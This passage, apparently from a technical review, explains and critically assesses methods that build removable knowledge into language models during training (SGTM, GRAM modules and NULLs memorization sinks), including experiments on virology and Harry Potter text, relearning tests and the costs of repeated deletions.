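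These results weaken the case for SGTM in narrow domains. A crude filter that removes too much can still be a good choice if the model learns the same general skills from the remaining text. But the keyword list came from papers collected for the same benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used for testing, so the filter may be less thorough on hazardous knowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover.

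The argument for SGTM is stronger where a strict filter would remove valuable knowledge, as it did with medicine and chemistry on Wikipedia. It would also be stronger if larger models could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues expect this, partly because research on data poisoning found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. But that research is only an analogy, because planting a specific behaviour with malicious documents is different from teaching a model virology.

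Cloud and colleagues also argue that filtering out weapons-related text may fail because a model can work out much of the same knowledge from general biology. They suggest that routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than any filter. None of their language experiments tests this, and one of their image experiments gives a reason for caution. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct pictures of the digits 5 to 9, and its compressed codes contained enough information to reconstruct 0 to 4 equally well. Weights may therefore still be useful for text that was never used to update them. In the image experiments, separating the digits required an extra penalty that discouraged the network from storing more than it needed.

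### Loss, scale and text in the prompt

Shilov and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept. Their models are too small to answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so they measured only how well the models predict text. A higher loss on biology articles does not show that a model can no longer help with a dangerous task. They did check that the increase in loss was spread over many tokens rather than caused by a few extreme ones. Hazardous text is also probably much rarer in real training data than biology is in Wikipedia, so the reserved weights would have fewer labelled examples to learn from.

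Both experiments used dense models, while many current models are mixtures of experts. REX applies similar gradient masks to experts, but in a model that has already finished training.

Even if SGTM worked perfectly at scale, a model trained with it could still read and apply a document that contains the deleted facts. Shilov and colleagues expect this weakness, and O'Brien and colleagues found it in their filtered models, which could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with retrieved text.

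## Domain modules that can be switched off: GRAM

SGTM reserves one group of weights for one unwanted domain. A developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted biosecurity lab and cybersecurity knowledge to a security firm needs a separate group for each domain. Each group has to learn its domain properly and switch off independently of the others.

Data filtering requires a separate training run for each of these versions. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), developed by Roland and colleagues, aims to produce all of them from a single run. It combines labelled modules like those of DEMix with masked gradients.

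### How the modules run and learn

GRAM starts from a dense transformer and adds several small feed-forward networks to every block, one for each restricted domain. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $E_1$ is the core module, a large ordinary feed-forward network, and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the small auxiliary modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. The label determines the other values during training, and the developer sets them afterwards, so there is no router. The core weights are the core module, attention, embeddings and all other shared parameters.

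Every training batch comes from one labelled dataset. The label and two probabilities, $p_{\text{cr}}$ (core robustness) and $p_{\text{as}}$ (auxiliary spread), determine what happens to it:

| Batch | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core; with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, also one random module | Everything that ran |
| Text from domain $i$ | Core and module $i$ | Module $i$ always; core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |

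Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler rule, in which the general weights never learn from restricted text, which would correspond to $p_{\text{as}}=0$. The main experiments used values of 0.3 and 0.5, so the general weights did learn from restricted text part of the time.

### Compute ratio

Like Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues convert losses into training compute. Their *compute ratio* expresses how far an ordinary model had to train to predict a domain equally well. The ordinary model, or baseline, is a dense transformer trained on all the data. They measure its loss on each domain at about 100 points during training and fit the curve

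$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached a loss $\ell$:

$$L^{-1}(\ell) = (A/\ell)^{1/\alpha} - s_0 .$$

The compute ratio is this number for the model under test, divided by the same number for the finished baseline.

Suppose $A=10$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $s_0=0$ for virology, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is $10\times 10{,}000^{-0.1}\approx 3.98$. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 4.20, the baseline reached that loss after $(10/4.20)^{10}\approx 5{,}850$ steps, so the compute ratio is about 0.59. A 5.5% higher loss therefore corresponds to 41% less training. If the baseline had improved faster, with $\alpha=0.3$, the same two losses would give a ratio of 0.84.

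A ratio of 1 matches the baseline, which is the goal for general text and retained domains. For removed domains, Roland and colleagues describe 0 as ideal, but no model that can process English could reach 0. Even a model trained without any virology papers can predict much of the text in one from its knowledge of grammar and general science. The useful comparison is therefore the ratio of a model trained on filtered data. A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the knowledge has gone, because models learn common patterns before specialised facts.

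### Why removal can work when the core also learns

If $p_{\text{as}}$ is 0.5, half of the virology batches update weights that the developers will keep. Deleting the virology module can still remove most of what the model learned about virology, probably for two reasons.

The virology module is always on when the core trains on labelled virology text, so absorption should limit how much the core learns from that text. The core learns from it only in combination with the module's output and is never trained to predict it alone. The module is mostly off for general text. With $p_{\text{cr}}=0.2$ and four modules, a given module is on in only one general batch in 20, so the core learns to predict general text without it.

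Roland and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but they varied $p_{\text{as}}$ in a small model trained on children's stories. The table gives compute ratios. For the last column, they fine-tuned the model on a small sample of the removed text.

| $p_{\text{as}}$ | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
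| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At $p_{\text{as}}=1$, restricted text can update the core freely. Deleting a module still lowers the ratio from 1.04 to 0.89, because the core relies on it, but a little fine-tuning then reverses almost all of the drop. Running the right module in the forward pass is therefore not enough for lasting removal. Limiting the core's updates makes the removal more durable, but it somewhat worsens performance on general text and does more harm to performance on the retained topics.

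The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, controls how well the core works with different modules on or off. At $p_{\text{cr}}=0$, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off, but only 0.87 with one on, since the modules had never processed general text. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At $p_{\text{cr}}=1$, a module was always on during training on general stories, and the score with every module off fell to 0.79. Raising $p_{\text{cr}}$ also made the modules less specialised and lowered the score on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3–0.5 for $p_{\text{as}}$ and 0.2–0.5 for $p_{\text{cr}}$.

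### Removing story topics

The main story experiment used a model with 26 million weights and 2 million short stories in 48 labelled topics. Four topics each got a module, and stories from the other 44 served as general text. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the general stories alone and four on the general stories plus one topic each.

The "removed" columns in the table compare GRAM with all modules off to the model trained only on general stories. The figures come from Roland and colleagues.

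| Topic | Retained, filtering | Retained, GRAM | Removed, filtering | Removed, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Retained topics averaged 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. Switching one module on had little effect on the removed topics. With the alien module on, deadline stories scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on general and alien stories.

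The results closely match filtering for every topic, but only the first two topics are demanding tests of removal. A model trained without stories about a bygone era already scores 0.90 on them, so there was little topic-specific knowledge to remove.

GRAM and filtering also gave similar results when the models relearned removed topics. After 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic, GRAM's score rose from 0.77 to 0.86 and filtering's from 0.78 to 0.87, averaged over all configurations. DEMix scored only 0.25 on general stories, which Roland and colleagues attribute to very unequal domain sizes and the lack of a shared core module.

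The few printed samples suggest that GRAM, unlike Cloud and colleagues' earlier method, removes a topic without damaging the model's fluency. Given a story in which a boy wakes to a whirring noise, GRAM introduced a small glowing alien when the alien module was on and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The filtered model also introduced a robot.

Roland and colleagues also increased the number of topics with their own module from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. General and retained scores stayed around 0.9. Scores on removed topics ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and rose somewhat with the number of topics, since each module had less text to learn from.

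### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The four restricted domains were virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, which stood in for a rare or private programming language. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general text included ordinary arXiv papers, processed in the same way as the restricted papers, so that removing a module would not simply remove what the model had learned about the format of scientific papers.

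Each module was a tenth as wide as the core module and had 49 million weights. Together, the four modules made the stored model about a quarter larger.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three main alternatives:

- *Filtering*, with a separate training run for each of the five versions.
- *LoRA branching*, which first trains one model on general text only and freezes it. Each domain then gets an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product adjusts the frozen feed-forward weights. The adapters train on an equal mixture of domain and general text, and each has as many weights as a GRAM module.
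- *MaxEnt*, a post-hoc method that starts from the baseline and trains it to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens on the forget data, while preserving performance elsewhere.

The table gives average compute ratios over five versions of the model, one with all restricted domains removed and four with one domain retained.

| Method | General text | Retained | Removed | Removed, after relearning |
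|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA branching | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looks best before relearning, which undoes most of its effect. GRAM gains 0.09 from relearning, about twice as much as filtering or LoRA branching. This small difference is what one would expect if the core had kept a little restricted knowledge from the batches that updated it.

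GRAM's apparent lead over filtering on retained domains is probably not real. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from learning all four domains together, but they also sampled restricted text three to four times as often for GRAM. They did this to compensate for a weakness in how the training program combined batches, which affected every method except the baseline. In a test at 200 million weights, this weakness lowered even an ordinary model's score on the restricted domains from 1.00 to 0.76, so it may largely explain why filtering scored only 0.82.

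The scores behind these averages also vary widely by domain. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The LoRA version scored 0.72 on cybersecurity even though its frozen base had never trained on the cybersecurity papers, so little of GRAM's high score there comes from leakage. A model trained on general papers and code can already predict most of the text in a cybersecurity paper.

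Roland and colleagues examined a few sentences token by token and found that deleting a module raised the loss almost entirely on specialist words, such as "viral", "misclassify" and "fission". An average over all tokens therefore understates the effect on specialist vocabulary.

A module can also run at partial strength, which makes partial access to its domain possible. When Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on that module's domain rose steadily with the number, while general performance stayed flat. As with Monet's masked experts, though, a developer who releases the weights would have to delete the module, not just switch it off.

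### LoRA branching as a rival

LoRA branching performs nearly the same as GRAM here, and removing its adapters is simpler to justify. As with a FlexOlmo expert, deleting an adapter leaves a model that never learned from that domain, provided the labels are correct. Deleting a GRAM module doesn't guarantee this, because training on the restricted text also changes GRAM's core.

In the abstract of an earlier version, Roland and colleagues called the method GR-MoE and wrote that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The later results show no such advantage when the labels are complete and one module is on.

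The shape of the added weights seems to matter little. In a test with models of 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the rival method's adapters as small feed-forward networks, and found that results depended mainly on the training procedure. They also point out that each restricted domain had little text, which favours adapters. With much more text per domain, a thin adapter might not have the capacity to learn it all.

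GRAM did better in two further experiments, one with several modules on at once and one with half the labels missing.

### Several modules at once

Four switches allow 16 combinations, which would need 16 training runs with filtering. But GRAM never trains on labelled text with more than one auxiliary module on, so there was no guarantee that they would work together. Roland and colleagues compared the virology module alone with all four:

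| Test text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all four on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all four on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

With all modules on, GRAM scored 0.95 on cybersecurity and 0.96 on nuclear physics, while the LoRA version scored 0.79 and 0.83. Both scored 0.84 on Lisp. Roland and colleagues describe GRAM's modules as combining cleanly, which is slightly generous because the score on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The modules still clearly combine better than the LoRA adapters.

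They have no firm explanation. One plausible cause is that GRAM's core is trained on general text with random modules switched on and so becomes robust to them, while the LoRA base is already frozen when its adapters are added. Each adapter also learns its corrections without accounting for the others.

The comparison may be unfair to LoRA, because a developer could train a separate adapter for every combination of domains instead of adding four adapters together. If each adapter needed roughly 80 million tokens per domain, half of them general text, the 11 combinations of two or more domains would take about 2.2 billion tokens, around a seventh of the number used to train the base model. That would be practical for four domains, but the number of combinations doubles with each new domain.

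### Half the labels missing

In the other experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights and hid the labels on half the training text, including both general and restricted text. Filtering and LoRA branching treated all unlabelled text as general. GRAM ran it through the core and every module and updated all of them. This required narrower modules, each 1.25% as wide as the baseline's feed-forward layer.

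The table shows results with all modules or adapters off.

| Method | General text | Removed | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branching | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

As with SGTM, absorption probably explains the advantage over filtering.

Relearning shrinks GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09. This does not necessarily mean that GRAM had hidden knowledge, because in the scaling experiments a filtered model of the same size with complete labels rose by a similar amount, from 0.50 to 0.66. The model filtered with half the labels had already learned from about 10 million unlabelled tokens per domain, so half a million more had no measurable effect. Against an attacker with half a million tokens of text, though, GRAM's practical advantage is 0.09.

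The test was easier than a real application in two ways. First, a random half of the labels were missing, so the labelled papers resembled the unlabelled ones. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual documents, such as forum posts that discuss virology in slang, and a module trained on journal papers might not respond to those. Roland and colleagues leave such non-random errors to future work. Second, they tested only the version with everything removed, so it is unclear how well the narrow modules would work for a user who is allowed access to virology knowledge.

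### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes to see how removal changes with scale. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion general tokens, and kept text from the restricted domains at 1% of that amount. The table shows versions that retained virology, so the removed domains are cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

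| Weights | Removed: filtering | GRAM | LoRA | After relearning: filtering | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 200M | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 800M | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 2B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

GRAM's results are close to those of filtering throughout, and its scores on general text stay between 0.90 and 0.96. This is the best evidence so far that masked gradients work beyond very small models, since SGTM's largest model had 254 million weights.

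The ratios fall mostly because of what the baseline learns. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small baseline improves on nuclear physics papers mainly by learning general language, which a filtered model learns equally well from other text. A larger baseline has learned more physics that can only be learned from the restricted papers, so models without that knowledge fall further behind.

But they fall behind only relative to their own baselines. A score of 0.42 means that the 5-billion-weight model, with those modules off, predicts restricted text as well as its baseline did after 42% of its training. That much training still takes more than 4,000 times the compute used to train the 50-million-weight baseline in full. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models know more about the removed domains in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more for misuse, and these experiments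 give no reason to expect it to fall as models grow.

The relearning results also make the large models look better because the attack stays the same size as the models grow. The attacker always gets 512 passages from each removed domain, or about half a million tokens, and may train on them for up to 200 passes. This is over a fifth of the baseline's training data from that domain at the smallest model size, but only about 0.2% at the largest. An attack that grew with the model would be a more informative test. Half a million tokens is also far less than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect that more text or compute would partly restore the removed domains even after filtering.

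At the largest size, GRAM's virology score with the module on is misleading. It scored 1.51, as if it had trained about 1.5 times as long as the baseline. By then Roland and colleagues had fixed the weakness in how the training program combined batches, but they were still sampling restricted text three to four times as often to compensate for it. They believe that with normal sampling, GRAM would have scored about the same as filtering.

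### From predicting text to serving users

All these models were trained only to predict text. Developers normally train a model further to follow instructions before offering it to users, and nobody has tested how this affects GRAM's modules. The core might come to depend on the modules if they were on during that training, or learn virology from any virology examples if they were off. Roland and colleagues say such training could either reinforce or erode the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

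Even after removal, a model may be able to work out dangerous information from its prompt. A commenter on a copy of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argues that GRAM remains useful even if a model could derive dangerous instructions from a large collection of virology papers. A company that runs a closed model could detect those papers in the prompt, and the attacker would need extra compute to process them. With an open model, nobody monitors what users type, so the extra compute would be the only remaining obstacle.

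## Removing single documents from a shared pool of neurons: NULLs

GRAM needs a separate module for every domain someone may want to remove. That is practical for four domains, and perhaps for twenty, but many deletion requests concern a single document, such as a news article or a biography. Wikipedia has about 6 million articles. If each had a module as large as those in GRAM's main experiment, the modules would have almost 300 trillion weights in total.

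In NULLs (natively unlearnable LLMs), documents share a pool of neurons. Each document gets its own combination of these neurons, determined by its identifier. The method builds on memorization sinks, an earlier design by the same researchers.

### Memorization sinks

Language models often memorise passages that occur many times in their training text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried to delete such passages from models that had already been trained. They trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 more stories repeated 128 times each. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated stories, using two localisation methods that Chang and colleagues had tested, including Hard Concrete. Removing the stories this way damaged the model more than removing memorised strings of random tokens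 did.

They argue that ordinary training stores natural text in the directions the model uses for language in general. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that memorising a passage requires a change $\Delta$ in the output. Storing it in a new direction adds $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the sum, while spreading it over the $k$ directions already in use adds at most about $2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/k$. Training therefore doesn't put the passage in a separate direction, where it would be easy to delete.

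Ghosal and colleagues next tried strict gradient masks, which let repeated stories update only one set of feed-forward neurons, the memorisation neurons, and let all other stories update only the rest. This model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. Deleting the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse, and this extra damage grew during training. The memorisation neurons had taken part in every prediction, so the other neurons had adapted to their output. SGTM reduces this problem by training on some ordinary text with the forget weights switched off.

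Memorization sinks restrict which neurons are active and do not modify the gradients. In the story experiment, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were always active. The other 30% were sinks, and each story activated its own fixed selection of 30% of the sinks. After training, the researchers switched off all the sinks.

An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. With its sinks switched off, the NULLs model had about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised the stories, so its shared neurons still held some of the memorised text. It predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. In larger models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, switching off the sinks closed at least half the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories.

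The method works only if a story activates the same sinks each time it appears. Random errors in 10% of the story identifiers did little harm, but errors in 50% were harmful. For the larger models, the identifier was a hash of the document's tokens, so a copy with one changed word would activate different sinks.

### A mask for each source

Switching off all the sinks removes everything stored in them. To remove one source at a time, Ghosal and colleagues keep the sinks available after training and control access to each source's selection of sinks. A source is any unit the developers may later want to remove, such as an article, a publisher or a group of pages on one topic.

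In the key-value notation used earlier, a feed-forward layer that processes text from source $s$ computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x,s)=\sum_i M_i(s)\,f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

The mask $M_i(s)$ is always 1 for *backbone* neurons. For a sink neuron, it is 1 if the neuron is in the selection for source $s$ and 0 otherwise. A pseudo-random number generator seeded with the source's identifier makes the selection, so the program can recreate any mask when needed. Attention and the embeddings have no mask and learn from every source.

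The Wikipedia model has 1 billion weights and treats each article title as a source. Every layer has 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks. Each article activates 100 of the sinks, so it uses 600 of the 8,500 neurons in a layer. Each sink is active for 1.25% of the articles, or about 75,000.

### Why facts settle in different places

Nobody tells the model which facts belong to one article. Suppose that only one article gives the year in which a village church was built. The separation should then develop as follows:

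1. Training on the article updates both the backbone and the article's 100 sinks, so both begin to learn the year.
2. Training continues with other articles. All of them update the backbone, but only one in 80 updates any given sink. These updates gradually overwrite the year, much faster in the backbone than in the sinks.
3. On the next pass through Wikipedia, the sinks still hold part of the fact, and training strengthens it.
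4. Once the sinks predict the year well, there is little error left to correct. The backbone stops learning the year, and any trace of it there keeps fading.

A fact that appears in thousands of articles, such as Paris being in France, mostly ends up in the backbone. Each article activates a different set of sinks, so one article's sinks learn from only a few of the mentions, while the backbone learns from all of them. The backbone soon predicts the fact, which leaves the sinks little to learn.

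The *Memorization Sinks* analysis expresses the role of interference in two bounds. Consider a passage that appears $k$ times in $N$ training steps of size $\gamma$. For the score of its correct next token, the contributions satisfy

$$\text{backbone} \le \gamma\left[k(1-c_{\min})-(N-k)\,\epsilon\,c_{\min}\right],$$
$$\text{sinks} \ge \gamma\left[k(1-c_{\max})-(N-k)\,\rho\,\epsilon\,c_{\max}\right].$$

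Here $\epsilon$ measures how similar the passage's activations are to those of other text, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are limits on the model's token probabilities. The first term in each bound represents learning and the second represents interference. For the sinks, the interference is multiplied by $\rho$, the fraction of other text that activates them (0.0125 in the Wikipedia model).

The proof assumes that only the layer's output weights change and that the passage's activations overlap with those of all other text. It covers only the interference, not the shrinking error in step 4. Ghosal and colleagues found some direct support in an experiment that repeated one story every 40 training steps. An ordinary model kept learning and forgetting the story, while the loss fluctuated much less in a model with sinks.

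The process depends on repetition. The Wikipedia model was trained on every article seven times, so the sinks could learn a fact over several passes. They could not do this with a document that appears only once in training, although the model would also memorise less of it.

### The truth ratio

To test whether the model knows a fact, Ghosal and colleagues took factual sentences from the articles and had GPT-5 turn each into a fill-in-the-blank question with several plausible wrong answers. The *truth ratio* compares the probabilities of the right answer $a$ and the wrong answers $a'$:

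$$\mathrm{TR}=\frac{P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\operatorname{mean}_{a'}\,P(a'\mid q)^{1/|a'|}},$$

where $q$ is the question and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponents prevent long answers from scoring lower merely because they have more tokens. If a two-token right answer has probability 0.09, its adjusted probability is 0.3. If the wrong answers average 0.1, the truth ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact.

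The measure comes from *TOFU* (2024), an unlearning benchmark that uses the inverse ratio, so high values there indicate forgetting. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that TOFU's measure of forgetting depends strongly on whether the reference is the original answer or a paraphrase. For NULLs, the meaning of the cutoff of 1 likewise depends on how plausible GPT-5's wrong answers are, so comparing two models on the same questions is safer than relying on the cutoff.

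### Removing one Wikipedia article

The main test compares two settings. The model uses the mask of the article that contains the fact in *Sink-On*, and the mask of the most similar other article in *Sink-Off*. The baseline is a separate model retrained without the article that contains the fact.

Ghosal and colleagues divided the facts into three groups:

- *Shared facts* appear in several articles.
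- *Inferred facts* appear in one article, but the retrained model still answers them correctly.
- *Unique facts* appear in one article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.

Sink-Off broadly matched retraining on all three types of fact. The average truth ratio fell sharply on unique facts and stayed about the same on inferred and shared facts. Withholding the mask was therefore much more selective than gradient ascent or NPO.

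The retrained model gets the unique facts wrong by definition. Sink-Off also gets them wrong but keeps the inferred facts, which suggests that withholding the mask has roughly the same effect as leaving the article out of training.

However, the test does not show where the shared facts are stored, because Sink-Off still activates a neighbouring article's sinks. If only two articles mention a fact, each article's sinks might have learned it separately, and the neighbour's sinks would then supply the answer. Repeating the test with every sink off would check for this, though the model never trained in that state.

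### Removing the Harry Potter books

The second experiment removed a larger source. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model of the same size on 3.8 billion tokens from C4 (a collection of web pages) and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning, made the books one additional cluster, and gave each cluster a mask. The comparison model trained only on the web pages.

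With the books' mask withheld, the model matched the comparison model in loss on the books' text and in truth ratio on 200 questions. Given the opening words of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with the mask on, and about a city council with it withheld. Neither continuation makes much sense, but only the one about Hogwarts contains knowledge of the books.

To test for hidden knowledge, they searched for unusual prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. They measured success by the *adversarial compression ratio*, the length of the reproduced passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. For example, a 50-token passage that can be produced by a 10-token prompt, but no shorter one, has a ratio of 5. With the mask withheld, the ratios were similar to those of the comparison model.

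They also fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. The model relearned at nearly the same rate as the comparison model and much more slowly than a standard transformer unlearned with NPO. In this test, withholding the mask was about as robust as data filtering.

However, both attacks leave the mask switched off. As with Monet's masked experts, anyone with the weights and the program could switch it back on. For Wikipedia, the seed is the article's title, so deleting all records of the mask would not keep it secret for long. The results therefore apply to a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls the masks.

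### How large the pool needs to be

Ghosal and colleagues first varied the size of the pool on a quarter of Wikipedia while keeping the number of sinks per article fixed. A larger pool reduced the overlap between masks and helped the model remember more facts from single articles. A smaller pool slightly widened the gap between Sink-Off and retraining, as expected if more interference in the sinks pushes some facts into the backbone. The gap stayed small at every pool size.

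With the overlap held fixed, increasing the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 raised the average truth ratio under Sink-On from about 1 to about 5.8. The Sink-Off results showed no consistent trend. The number of sinks therefore seems to affect mainly how much the model learns from an article, with little effect on how much remains when the mask is withheld.

Sharing neurons in this way caused no measurable loss of general ability. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, against 55.5% for a standard transformer with the same number of weights, and both models were about equally good at recalling facts from single articles. The benchmark comparison is undemanding because both models are weak. On Winogrande, where guessing scores 50%, they scored 53% and 51%.

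### What permanent deletion does to other articles

To remove a source permanently, the developers can set the weights of all its sinks to zero. Other articles use those sinks too. Two articles share an average of

$$100\times\frac{100}{8{,}000}=1.25$$

sinks in each layer, so one deletion disables 1.25% of another article's sinks. After $K$ deletions, the expected share is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{100}{8{,}000}\right)^K .$$

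| Articles deleted | Sinks disabled in every other article (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 72 |
| 366 | 99 |

Deleting 55 of the 6 million articles disables half the sinks of each remaining article, and deleting 366 leaves the average article with one. The limit depends on the pool size divided by the mask size, which is 80, so the huge number of possible masks does not raise it. If the masks did not overlap, the pool would have room for only 80 articles. A pool ten times as large would allow about 550 deletions before half the sinks were disabled.

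How much knowledge the other articles would lose is uncertain, but the experiment on mask size gives a rough idea. A model trained with 50 sinks per article had an average truth ratio of only about 1. A model trained with 100 per article would probably do no better after losing half of them, since the remaining sinks were trained together with the missing ones. Zeroing sinks does not alter the backbone, so knowledge shared by many articles should survive better.

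Ghosal and colleagues describe permanent zeroing as an option, but in their experiments they only withhold masks. They do not test how damage accumulates over many deletions.

Such a test matters because developers will rarely receive just one deletion request. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on repeated unlearning, says that the order of successive requests should not affect the final behaviour, and that a new deletion should neither bring back removed knowledge nor reduce general ability. Zeroing meets the first requirement because the same sinks end up at zero in any order. It also does not restore anything it has already removed, but each deletion reduces what the model knows from other articles.

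Repeated removal requests also cause problems for post-hoc methods. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), four consecutive requests to remove news text with SimNPO lowered the score for retained knowledge by 37%. Adding a training term that separates forget data from retain data reduced the drop to 3%, but forgetting became weaker with each request. In a simple calculation, *SoK* shows that a method that reduces a model's usefulness by 3% per request would reduce it by about 45% after 20 requests. An attacker could also send many requests to ruin a model, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) includes this attack in its threat model. With zeroing, a few hundred requests would disable nearly all the sinks.

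### Withholding masks instead

Withholding masks avoids the cumulative damage because it changes no weights, no matter how many the program withholds. The program stops applying the deleted article's combination of sinks, and every other article keeps all of its sinks.

Other articles still use the individual sinks, but rarely enough of them at once to reproduce the deleted combination. Among 6 million random masks, even the one closest to a given article's mask would share only about 10 of its 100 sinks, so accidental recall through another mask is unlikely.

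The weights still contain the article's knowledge, though, so withholding its mask is closer to access control than to deletion. Retraining one data partition, as in SISA, takes much more computation but removes the data exactly. A company could combine the two by withholding masks immediately and leaving the articles out of its next training run. It could also reserve non-overlapping sinks for the few sources it is most likely to have to delete.

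*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes an image classifier that avoids the overlap by using an external memory bank with one entry for each training image. Deleting an entry leaves the others intact. However, the memory grows with every image, and the design is meant to keep image-specific information out of the classifier's ordinary weights but does not guarantee it.

### Choosing the mask for a question

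During training, each text is labelled with the article it comes from, but a user's question has no such label. Ghosal and colleagues propose storing an average vector for each source's training text, computing a vector for the user's text, and activating the mask of the source with the most similar vector. Deleting a source's stored vector would prevent the program from selecting that source's mask.

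The Sink-On results do not test this search, because they use the correct mask from the start. In practice, the program would sometimes choose the wrong article out of 6 million, and the model would then fail on facts that it could have recalled with the correct mask. A short question such as "When was the church built?" contains little information about which article is the right one.

The program also selects only one source, but a question comparing the populations of two small towns may need facts from both towns' articles. Activating both masks might help, but the model never trained with two masks active at once. GRAM's results with several modules suggest that training with random combinations of masks could make this more reliable.

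### Requests that cross source boundaries

A developer has to define the sources before training, and the definition determines what can be removed later. The Harry Potter model has one mask for all seven books, so removing only one of them would mean withholding all seven. For copyright, Ghosal and colleagues suggest defining sources by author or publisher, while privacy requests may need a source for each document. They leave open how to handle requests that match no predefined source.

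Deletion requests that cover several sources can fail even when every source has its own mask. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) defines a deletion request as a group of records, which may include everything from one user or organisation. Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove 500 articles, 200 of which name the same informant, whom no other publication has named. Because each article has its own mask, the name counts as a fact shared between sources and probably ends up in the backbone. Withholding all 500 masks would then leave the name in the model, although a model trained without the articles would never have learned it. One mask for the whole newspaper would handle this request better, but the developer could no longer remove articles individually.

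The same problem makes article-level masks a poor way to remove a hazardous domain. If every virology paper is its own source, the central methods of virology appear in thousands of sources, so the backbone learns them. Withholding the masks of all virology papers would then remove mainly the details specific to each paper. To remove a whole domain, developers would have to give all its papers the same mask before training, with enough sinks to hold the knowledge they share.

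## Moving knowledge in a trained model into removable experts: REX

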